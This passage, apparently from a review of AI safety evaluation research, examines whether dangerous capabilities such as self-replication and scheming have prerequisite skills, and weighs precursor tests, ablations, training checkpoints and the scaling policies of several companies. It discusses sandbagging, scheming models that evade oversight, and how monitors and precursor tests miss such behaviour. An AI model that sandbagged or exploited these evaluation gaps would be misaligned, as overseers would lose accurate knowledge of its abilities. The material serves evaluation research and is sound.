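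Testing that possibility requires cases of unprompted sandbagging, because without them every skill would pass a test of necessity. The institute hasn't found any such cases. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose.

Evaluators also have trouble recognising sabotage. The institute found that monitors sometimes confuse sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on difficult tasks. Weak models make the most honest mistakes and are also the most likely to lack the proposed prerequisite, so a monitor that mistakes their errors for sabotage will produce false counterexamples.

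### Whether the weakest skill limits a combined task

Replication and sabotage both combine several skills. If a model's weakest skill limits how well it does on a combined task, a low score on any one component would be reassuring. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on harmless tasks in *Law of the Weakest Link* (2025). They scored 17 models, mostly from 2024, on seven single skills, such as coding, reasoning, Spanish and image recognition, and on seven pairs of those skills. An AI judge graded the answers using examples that human experts had rated.

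In 58 cases, a model scored more than three points higher on one skill in a pair than on the other. Its score on the combined task was below both single-skill scores in 38 of these cases, and between them but closer to the lower one in the other 20.

Each comparison is within a single model, so general capability can't explain the result as it can explain an empty corner across many models. But the difficulty of the tests might explain it. Combined tasks had a lower average score (58.67, against 65.72 for single skills), and a combined score below both single scores doesn't show that the weaker skill was the cause. The weaker skill was also often the same across models. For example, image recognition was weaker than Spanish in all twelve models tested on questions that combined them. Their combined scores may have been close to their image scores just because both tests involved difficult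 images.

The 20 cases in between also show that the weaker score isn't a strict upper limit. Llama 3.1 405B scored 47.90 on using tools and 69.19 on coding, but 52.23 on tasks that required both. The tests differ in difficulty, so the same score on two tests can reflect different levels of skill. An evaluator therefore can't treat a model's lowest component score as the highest it could reach on a dangerous task.

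The researchers also changed skills directly by giving two models written advice aimed at one skill at a time. This avoids the problem of test difficulty, because the questions stay the same. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. Advice on reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.85 points but lowered its image score by 0.99 and its score on tasks that combined the two by 3.46. Advice on images raised its image score by 3.71 and its combined score by 4.58, but lowered its reasoning score by 1.36. For ten of the 18 combined scores across both models, one skill improved and the other declined. In nine of those ten, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill.

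This is better evidence than the original comparison, though the changes were small and the advice may have affected more than the skill it targeted. Raising the lower of two skill scores doesn't always raise the combined score. With advice on images, Gemini 1.5 Flash's image score rose from 56.81 to 63.00 and its reasoning score fell from 63.25 to 59.91. The lower of the two was therefore about three points higher than before, but the combined score barely changed, going from 51.74 to 51.61. A required skill sets only an upper limit on the combined score, and something else apparently kept the model below that limit.

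## Evidence from training checkpoints and from removing a skill

An evaluator who compares finished models sees each one only after it has acquired all its skills. Researchers can learn more about whether Y depends on X by checking which appears first during training, or by removing X from a model and measuring the effect on Y. So far they have done this mainly with small models and harmless skills.

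### Which comes first in training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and some publish them. Researchers have used these checkpoints to study how models learn to copy. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie", a model that can copy will predict "Curie". It does this with attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A previous-token head records at each word which word came before it, so the position of "Curie" records "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, an induction head uses this information to locate "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

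Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked whether the previous-token head forms before the copying ability in seven public suites of checkpoints, five from the Pythia family and one each from OLMo and OLMo-2. The head counted as formed once its score reached 0.10. Copying counted as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by 2 nats, about a sevenfold increase in the probability it gives to the right word. Howe fixed both rules before examining the OLMo families. An earlier rule based on half of each model's maximum had failed on Pythia because of one outlying score.

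In all seven suites, the head appeared before the model could copy. Each family has a public checkpoint at which the model has the head but can't yet copy.

| Family | Training text so far (tokens) | Score of the head | Gain from repetition (nats) | Copying present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

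The five Pythia suites share important training settings, and all began to copy at the same point. The seven suites therefore count as about three independent cases, which is too few to rule out frequent exceptions.

Howe also trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting point. The order in which the models formed the head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps before the model learned to copy, or about 15% of the training run.

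In other runs, Howe made copying impossible. Ten models trained on text without repetition developed neither the head nor the copying ability. The missing repetition explains both absences, because the head was useful only for copying in that artificial language, so these runs don't support the claim that the head is a prerequisite. In a second language, knowing the previous word helped with the task itself, and the head formed in all ten runs where copying was blocked. Those runs are consistent with the head being necessary for copying, but a developer who used it as a warning sign would have had a false alarm every time. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint.

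Evaluators usually test whole skills rather than single components. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They built 38 of the tasks by combining others, for example putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. Models reached a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but the order was much less consistent when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

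In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues compared, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. These 22 cases (29%) contradict the expected order, since the researchers had designed every combined task to depend on its components. A component test may have been harder to pass than the combined one, or a model may have learned to turn "run" into "RUNNING" directly, without adding "-ing" and capitalising as separate steps. An evaluator who finds Y before its supposed prerequisite X in a training run has a possible counterexample, but needs to check the tests before accepting it.

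### Precursors that appear only for hard tasks

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for a precursor to a skill that researchers could detect without knowing how the skill works. Billa trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa used a measure called RankMe to estimate how many dimensions each model used to represent a task internally. The estimate fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered.

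For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the low point came before the model reached 50% accuracy in all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed. Easy tasks often showed no detectable gap, because the models learned them while the number was still falling. Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, showed the same contrast. The precursor came about 49,000 steps before the model began to succeed at a difficult logical deduction task, but seven easier benchmarks showed no such gap.

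This makes such precursors less useful as warnings. Tasks generally become easier as models grow, so a dangerous capability that was preceded by a clear signal in a small model might appear without one in a large model.

The perfect record on hard tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The fall happened at about the same time for every task, and Billa classified tasks as hard or easy by how late the models learned them. Any event in the first thousand steps will precede a skill that takes several thousand steps to learn, whether or not the skill depends on it.

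Billa tried to test for causation by freezing one layer of the smallest model during the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Billa concluded that the experiment gave no reliable causal evidence.

Checkpoints have an advantage over a leaderboard because the developer, architecture and most of the training data stay the same. However, general capability still rises throughout training, so one skill appearing before another doesn't show that the second needs the first. The order can also depend on the training material. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that changing the curriculum changed the order in which models learned component and combined tasks. Testing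 an order observed in training requires an intervention, as does testing the causal order that Jin and colleagues inferred from finished models.

### Removing a skill, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has a model that can replicate itself and wants to know whether replication requires coding. The evaluator first disables the parts of the model that seem responsible for coding, which researchers call ablation, and confirms that the model can no longer code. The evaluator then repeats the replication trial and tests some unrelated skills. Finally, the evaluator trains a new model while preventing it from learning to code, and checks whether it learns to replicate by another route.

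| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model can still code | The ablation failed, so the trial tests nothing |
| It can't code but still replicates | Coding isn't necessary |
| It can't code or replicate, and unrelated skills have gone too | The ablation may simply have broken the model |
| It can't code or replicate, but unrelated skills survive | This model relied on coding, or on something removed with it |
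| A new model never learns to code but can replicate | Coding isn't necessary |
| A new model learns neither | Coding may be necessary, at least with this kind of training |

Copying is one of the few abilities for which researchers have carried out most of these steps. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how removing the previous-token heads from two finished models affected copying, compared with removing a matched set of random heads.

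| Model | Copying accuracy before | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |

In Pythia, only removing the previous-token heads stopped the model from copying. The OLMo result is weaker because that model's score started at 1%, and removing random heads changed it more than removing the previous-token heads did.

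*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a component in a finished model shows only that the component is necessary at that checkpoint. The review describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues instead supplied the component's function, by building previous-token information into the attention calculation. The copying circuit could then form within a single layer, whereas Howe's ordinary one-layer models never learned to copy. Copying in this way therefore requires information about the previous token, but something other than the usual attention head can provide it.

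Researchers can also supply a component at different strengths to test how much of it a model needs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed one head's attention in an induction-like pattern throughout training and varied the noise in the pattern to find how strong it had to be before it changed the course of learning.

### Training a model without the supposed prerequisite

In-context learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. It improves sharply at about the time models learn to copy, so researchers suspected that the copying circuit produced many kinds of in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a model with a billion parameters from scratch. They excluded words the model could have copied, which made up 31.7% of the training text, from the score that guides learning.

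After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers had excluded the same amount of text at random, scored 93.5%. The first model therefore copied poorly because of which text the researchers excluded rather than how much.

They then tested in-context learning on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the examples. For instance, after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing, the model should pair Egypt with Cairo. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. With those answers excluded, the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both acquired the ability at similar points in training.

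The experiment shows that this kind of in-context learning does not require a strong copying ability, though an observer of ordinary training runs could easily have concluded that it does. The model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs no copying at all. A stricter version cut copying by 89%, and its model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly when copied answers were excluded. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a larger model gave similar results.

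### Benchmark Profiling

Copying depends on a few components that researchers can locate. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) applied ablation to ten much broader abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and factual knowledge. An AI model generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, and human experts identified the intended ability in 92.2% of sampled questions.

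For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how much every weight in the model mattered for answering those questions. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in its feed-forward layers to zero and ran ten standard benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score (AIS) measures the damage:

AIS = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − score by chance)

An AIS of 1 means that the ablation lowers the model's score to the level of guessing, and an AIS of 0 means that the score doesn't change. The AIS would be the probability of necessity, calculated over questions instead of models, if guessing never earned any points, the ablation removed the whole ability, and losing the ability never helped.

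The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Ability removed | GSM8K (school mathematics) | LogiQA (logic) | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
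| Understanding relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 | 0.122 |

The highest score for any ability and benchmark was 0.33, so even in that case the model kept two-thirds of its performance. This would be strong evidence that the ability wasn't necessary if ablation had removed it completely. But Kim and colleagues measured the effect of ablation on benchmarks, which doesn't show how much of each ability remained. The scores are better read as rough estimates of how much an ability contributes to performance.

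They may also include general damage. On MBPP, all ten ablations had an AIS between 0.09 and 0.13. This could mean coding draws about equally on ten abilities, or that zeroing 1% of the important weights harms coding whatever those weights do. Zeroing random weights as a control would help distinguish these two explanations.

Ablating weights throughout the model, including the attention layers, did far more collateral damage than ablating only those in the feed-forward layers. Removing quantitative reasoning from the feed-forward layers lowered the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, while removing it from all layers lowered the score to 9.0% and left the model unable to write a sensible answer to anything. An evaluator who saw only the second result might mistake this general damage for evidence that school mathematics requires quantitative reasoning.

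The negative scores on LogiQA mean that the model did slightly better without the ability, so monotonicity fails here too. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Removing the ability to recall details from a passage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an AIS of 0.33 for this drop, but the full table of scores lists 0.09.

### From copying to dangerous capabilities

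Hacking and deception are broader than copying, and nobody has traced them to a handful of attention heads. Howe names this as one obstacle to using such methods on the most advanced models, since most capabilities of concern have no known precursor inside the model. Another obstacle is that developers train each large model only once, without matching runs that block the capability.

The steps also need very different amounts of computation. For an eight-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues could locate an ability in about 25 minutes on eight GPUs and remove it in five minutes on one. Training a model again without the ability would test for another route to the behaviour, but it could take as much computation as the original training, and only the model's developer might have the resources to do it.

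Outside evaluators can't remove a skill from a model without its weights, and they can study its training only if the developer has kept and shared the checkpoints. Open models are the obvious place to start. An evaluator could take Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated in the hacking study, try to remove its coding ability, and repeat the trial with ready-made installation tools available. If the model still replicated without that ability, it would be a counterexample to the claim that coding is a prerequisite, and leaderboards rarely contain such cases.

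### Reading requirements from the task

Evaluators can also assess what a task appears to demand, which doesn't require intervening on models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales. The scales cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and sources of difficulty such as the length of a task. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 4.

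GPT-4o assigned the ratings, following written rules with examples. On a sample of 900 ratings, its average agreement with a human consensus was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The researchers tested 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To limit interference from other demands, they estimated success at each level using only questions rated no higher than that level on any other scale.

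The ratings predicted which questions a model would answer correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, says the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o.

This approach can estimate a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so it doesn't require weights or a large collection of models. An evaluator could rate a replication task before any model had completed it. But the method assumes that the rated abilities are necessary for the task, which is what ablation is meant to test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a task's ratings as the requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy". A rater may assume that a replication task requires the model to write an installer,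 and so give it a high rating for coding, even though a ready-made command would do.

The ratings aren't strict limits either. A model with an ability of 3 answers half the questions at level 3, and probably some at level 4, so a rating above the model's ability doesn't rule out success on a dangerous task. The demands also tend to occur together. Ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with those on two other scales, which makes it hard to tell which demand caused a failure. The general capability factor creates a similar problem when evaluators compare models. Zhou and colleagues add that the current scales cover only text and that their set has very few good questions at level 5 or above, where many dangerous tasks would probably belong.

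Ratings and ablation can give conflicting results for the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues rated a typical GSM8K question at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 0 for inductive reasoning. But when Kim and colleagues removed these abilities from Llama, the AIS on GSM8K was similar for both, at 0.060 for quantitative reasoning and 0.050 for inductive reasoning. The two studies define the abilities somewhat differently, and the raters may have missed a demand, but it is more likely that the ablation damaged more than inductive reasoning. An evaluator could check this by testing the ablated model on simple arithmetic.

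## Using a prerequisite claim in safety decisions

Suppose a developer believes that replication requires hacking. In an inability argument, the developer shows that a finished model can't hack, concludes that it can't replicate, and releases it without precautions against replication. In an early-warning argument, no model can hack yet, so the developer keeps training stronger models and plans to add precautions once one can hack. The early-warning argument also depends on how much a model that can hack must still improve before it can replicate.

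### The inability argument

The argument is short:

1. Replication requires hacking.
2. This model can't hack.
3. Therefore, this model can't replicate.

The claim that replication requires hacking has to account for any substitutes for hacking that are available where the model will run. The claim that the model can't hack depends on a valid test, good elicitation, and the model not gaining the skill later. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might be partly competent at several component skills and learn the rest from its context while working on a task. Evaluators would struggle to predict when this could happen.

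Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply this kind of argument to scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs splits the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

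An inability argument is an argument that the model probably can't scheme. The proposed prerequisite for scheming is "scheming reasoning". To have it, a model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must be able to work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and to choose and carry out a response, such as playing along for a while, evading the oversight or trying to change the overseers' goals.

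Scheming requires this ability almost by definition, so the hard part is showing that a model lacks it. A model might reason openly in its output, disguise the reasoning there, or do it internally where no monitor can read it.

If a model is incapable of scheming reasoning, it can't deliberately underperform, so evaluators could rule out sandbagging as the cause of its low scores on other dangerous tasks. Balesni and colleagues point out that evaluators can't use this argument to defend the test for scheming reasoning itself. That would be circular, because a model capable of scheming reasoning might fail the test on purpose.

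A sound argument that a model can't scheme doesn't rule out other harms. For example, a malicious person could fine-tune the model to slip vulnerabilities into important software, even if the model couldn't have devised the plan itself.

### The risk that remains after a model fails the test

A developer is rarely certain of either premise, so it helps to calculate how much risk is left. Let

- p be the probability that replication really requires hacking,
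- m be the probability that the test misses hacking skill in a model that has it,
- h be the probability, before the test, that the model can hack, and
- q be the probability that the model can replicate if a lack of hacking skill doesn't stop it.

If the model fails the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it can hack anyway:

a = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

The argument works only if replication requires hacking and the model really can't hack. If these are independent, the probability of both is p(1 − a), so

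remaining risk = q × [1 − p(1 − a)]

Suppose p is 90%, m is 20%, h is 50% and q is 20%. Then a is about 17% and the remaining risk is 5%, down from 11% before the test. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| The test never misses (m = 0) | 2.0% |
| Replication certainly requires hacking (p = 100%) | 3.3% |
| The test misses half the time (m = 50%) | 8.0% |
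| The necessity claim is as likely false as true (p = 50%) | 11.7% |
| The model could probably hack before the test (h = 90%) | 13.6% |

Even a perfect test can't reduce the risk below q(1 − p), which is 2% here. To reduce it to 0.1%, the developer would need to be at least 99.5% sure that replication requires hacking, and observing a few models that replicate can't justify that much confidence.

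The last row shows that failing the same test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If most new models can hack, a model that fails the test probably has the skill and the test missed it.

A second prerequisite would help if the two arguments failed independently. Suppose replication also required server administration, with the same probabilities. Each argument would fail 25% of the time and both would fail 6.25% of the time, leaving a risk of 1.25%. In practice, the risk would be higher, because one poor scaffold could cause the evaluations to miss both skills, and a generally strong model would probably have both.

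### The early-warning argument and the gap it needs

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart) describes the procedure that developers seem to follow for future models. Evaluators work out how such a model could cause harm, choose capabilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and design tasks to measure them. They try to get current models to do these tasks. If a model succeeds, the developer stops until it has sufficient precautions.

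The paper lists seven assumptions behind this procedure:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant threat.
- The tasks are good measures of the precursors.
- The dangerous capability requires the precursors.
- The evaluators bring out the models' full ability on the tasks.
- The gap between precursor and danger is large enough.
- The evaluators track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms.
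- Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to do the tracking if developers had to report honestly. But they think nobody can yet justify the assumptions about the gap or necessity. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

The inability argument doesn't need a gap, but a warning is useful only if

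gap between X and Y > wait until the next test + time needed to prepare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives an idea of the wait between full assessments. It required a new one when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

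Suppose a developer tests only at each fourfold increase in effective compute, and replication takes twice as much effective compute as hacking. If hacking skill is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests (on a logarithmic scale), a test will fall between the appearance of hacking skill and the appearance of replication only half the time, since log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Otherwise, the first model found to have hacking skill will already be able to replicate. Even when a test falls between the two, the tested model will on average be only a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute away from replication.

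Developers don't know how large these gaps are. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. A better scaffold can also close a gap without further training.

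A precursor also fails as a warning if current models already have it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* gives an illustrative list of scheming precursors, and one of the later stages includes lying about one's own capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that even much older open models can do this when told to. A developer who had chosen that precursor as a warning sign would have had to act model generations ago, and would now need a later precursor, with less time between it and scheming.

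A warning sign doesn't have to be a prerequisite. If hacking skill always appeared a year before replication only because developers worked on it first, it would still be a good warning sign for as long as they kept to that order.

### A model of detection rates

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, calculate how likely a set of tests is to notice that models have crossed a danger threshold. They place all dangers on one scale, here from 0 to 10, and give the tests a detection rate r(y) at each level y. Once the true level has risen from the threshold y* to yₜ, the probability that no test has detected the crossing is

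P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to yₜ

In the paper's examples, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per period. The results imply that the better set of tests has a detection rate of 2 and the worse set a rate of 0.5. The better set almost always detects the crossing, with an average lag of half a period. The worse set misses it a little under 10% of the time, and when it detects the crossing, the lag averages 1.5 periods.

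They then assume that evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so that the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the better set and 40% for the worse one. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The integral starts at the threshold, so tests of less dangerous precursors can't detect when a model crosses it. But they keep the estimated level of danger close to the true level, so the developer can see when the threshold is near. When Bova and colleagues concentrated testing above level 6 instead, the estimate was far too low by the time models reached the threshold. They recommend investing in both harder tests and tests close to what current models can do.

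The model can't help decide whether a particular precursor is a prerequisite, because a single scale of danger already assumes that capabilities come in a fixed order. An AI system that could replicate but not hack couldn't be placed on that scale. The detection rates are also illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real tests.

### Tripwires, limit tests and a standard list

Companies and researchers have tried to write precursors into rules. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, discusses commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", where capability X is the tripwire. The six proposed tripwires include the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

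A tripwire capability is itself dangerous, so developers need a way to tell whether a model has it before the model causes harm. Karnofsky therefore pairs tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through an equally difficult but harmless task. If a model does well on such a test, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, since no practical test could then show otherwise.

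Limit tests are expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper ones. Karnofsky suggests that a team can design any test it can argue is a prerequisite for doing well on the limit test. This makes the necessity claim much easier to check, because evaluators can't safely observe whether a model that fails a biology quiz could help someone build a weapon, but they can observe whether it passes the limit test. A single model that failed the quiz and passed the limit test would show that the quiz isn't a prerequisite. Evaluators would still have to argue that nobody could build the weapon with a model that fails the limit test, and that would be false if someone found an unexpected route.

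*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* proposes a shared list of precursors for each dangerous capability, using scheming as its example. Standards bodies such as ISO would agree the list, and companies would adopt it in their safety policies. If a model had one of these precursors, the developer would pause development or deployment unless it could make a solid case that the model was safe. The paper argues that this would be clearer than existing thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people could interpret differently.

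The paper also considers the objection that researchers understand capabilities too poorly to write such a list, and that models change too fast for a process that usually takes about three years at ISO. It replies that experts could start with the precursors they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum could move faster. Neither reply addresses the possibility that the experts agree on a precursor that isn't necessary. Companies now use different lists, so one company's tests might catch what another's miss, but with a single list they would all miss the same things.

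### What company frameworks say about precursors

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used one precursor, the ability to perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, for both kinds of argument. The policy set two thresholds for automated AI research, the lower being the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model lacked the precursor, Anthropic would consider both thresholds ruled out. Once a model had it, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stricter security standard by then. The company also regarded the precursor as an important checkpoint on the way to autonomous replication.

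Such a checkpoint can rule out a danger only while models fail it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that doing so required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe. For sabotage, this argument may at first rely heavily on what models can't do, but later it will probably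 also need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. On automated research, Anthropic says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

The inability argument is still in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists two limitations that correspond to weaknesses of prerequisite claims: the capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, and they might change suddenly with scale.

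OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since issued new versions. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Google DeepMind's original framework explicitly discussed a safety buffer between warning and danger, while OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* compares how the companies broke down autonomy at that time. OpenAI listed seven components, including programming, self-replication and resource acquisition, while Google DeepMind listed only two, acquiring resources and sustaining additional copies of the model. According to the paper, the problem with the companies' thresholds was that they were levels of capability, which need not be causally related, so a model did not necessarily have to pass through them.

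### Whether to test the target or its precursors

After a back-test showed that its precursor tests predicted scheming poorly, Apollo Research advised evaluators to try measuring a dangerous capability directly first. People at Apollo had earlier made much of the case for precursors, in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*.

Defenders of precursors answer that a direct test may come too late. If a developer discovers that a model can scheme only after training is finished, it may not have the necessary safeguards ready. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* argues that earlier notice would give researchers time to study the risk and develop protections. Barnett and Thiergart distrust precursor tests, but their work supports the case for early warning because merely training a powerful misaligned model, or using it inside the company, could lead to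 a loss of control. For some targets, evaluators also have no safe or reliable direct test.

A developer can follow Apollo's advice for its current model and still use precursors to plan for the next one. The conflict is harder to resolve for targets that nobody can test. Apollo needed its tests for scheming to discover that its precursors worked badly. Without such a test, evaluators can't check a precursor against the target, so they would be relying on precursors where they know least about how well those precursors work. A limit test partly solves this by letting evaluators compare the precursor with something that is safe and difficult.

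### The evidence each use needs

An argument that a model can't perform a dangerous behaviour because it lacks a prerequisite skill needs a convincing reason why nothing could substitute for that skill where the model will be deployed. It also needs serious attempts to find a counterexample among strong models that lack the skill. The absence of a counterexample in a table of published scores is far too weak to justify 99.5% confidence.

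The evaluators must also show that the model lacks the skill, and training it on correct examples is one of the better ways to check. Balesni and colleagues warn that the examples have to suit the model. If it solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it on exact mathematical solutions could make it stop using simulations and score below its actual ability. They also recommend testing each time general capability rises by a set amount, because an unexpected drop in a stronger model's score could indicate sandbagging.

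An early-warning argument can rest on a less certain necessity claim if the developer also tests for the target directly, since that test could catch a model that reached the target without the precursor. Unlike an inability argument, though, it requires evidence about timing. Evaluators would have to record when the precursor and the target appeared in several developers' models, and test often enough to measure the time between them. They should also count false alarms, because a developer who has stopped for several warnings without finding any danger may ignore the next one.

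The smallest gap matters more than the average. Suppose that in five developers' models, replication took 2, 3, 3, 6 and 10 times as much effective compute as hacking. A developer who planned for the average gap of 4.8 would have had too little warning in three of the five cases. Planning for the smallest gap would be safer, but if the next gap comes from the same distribution, there is about a one in six chance that it will be smaller than all five.
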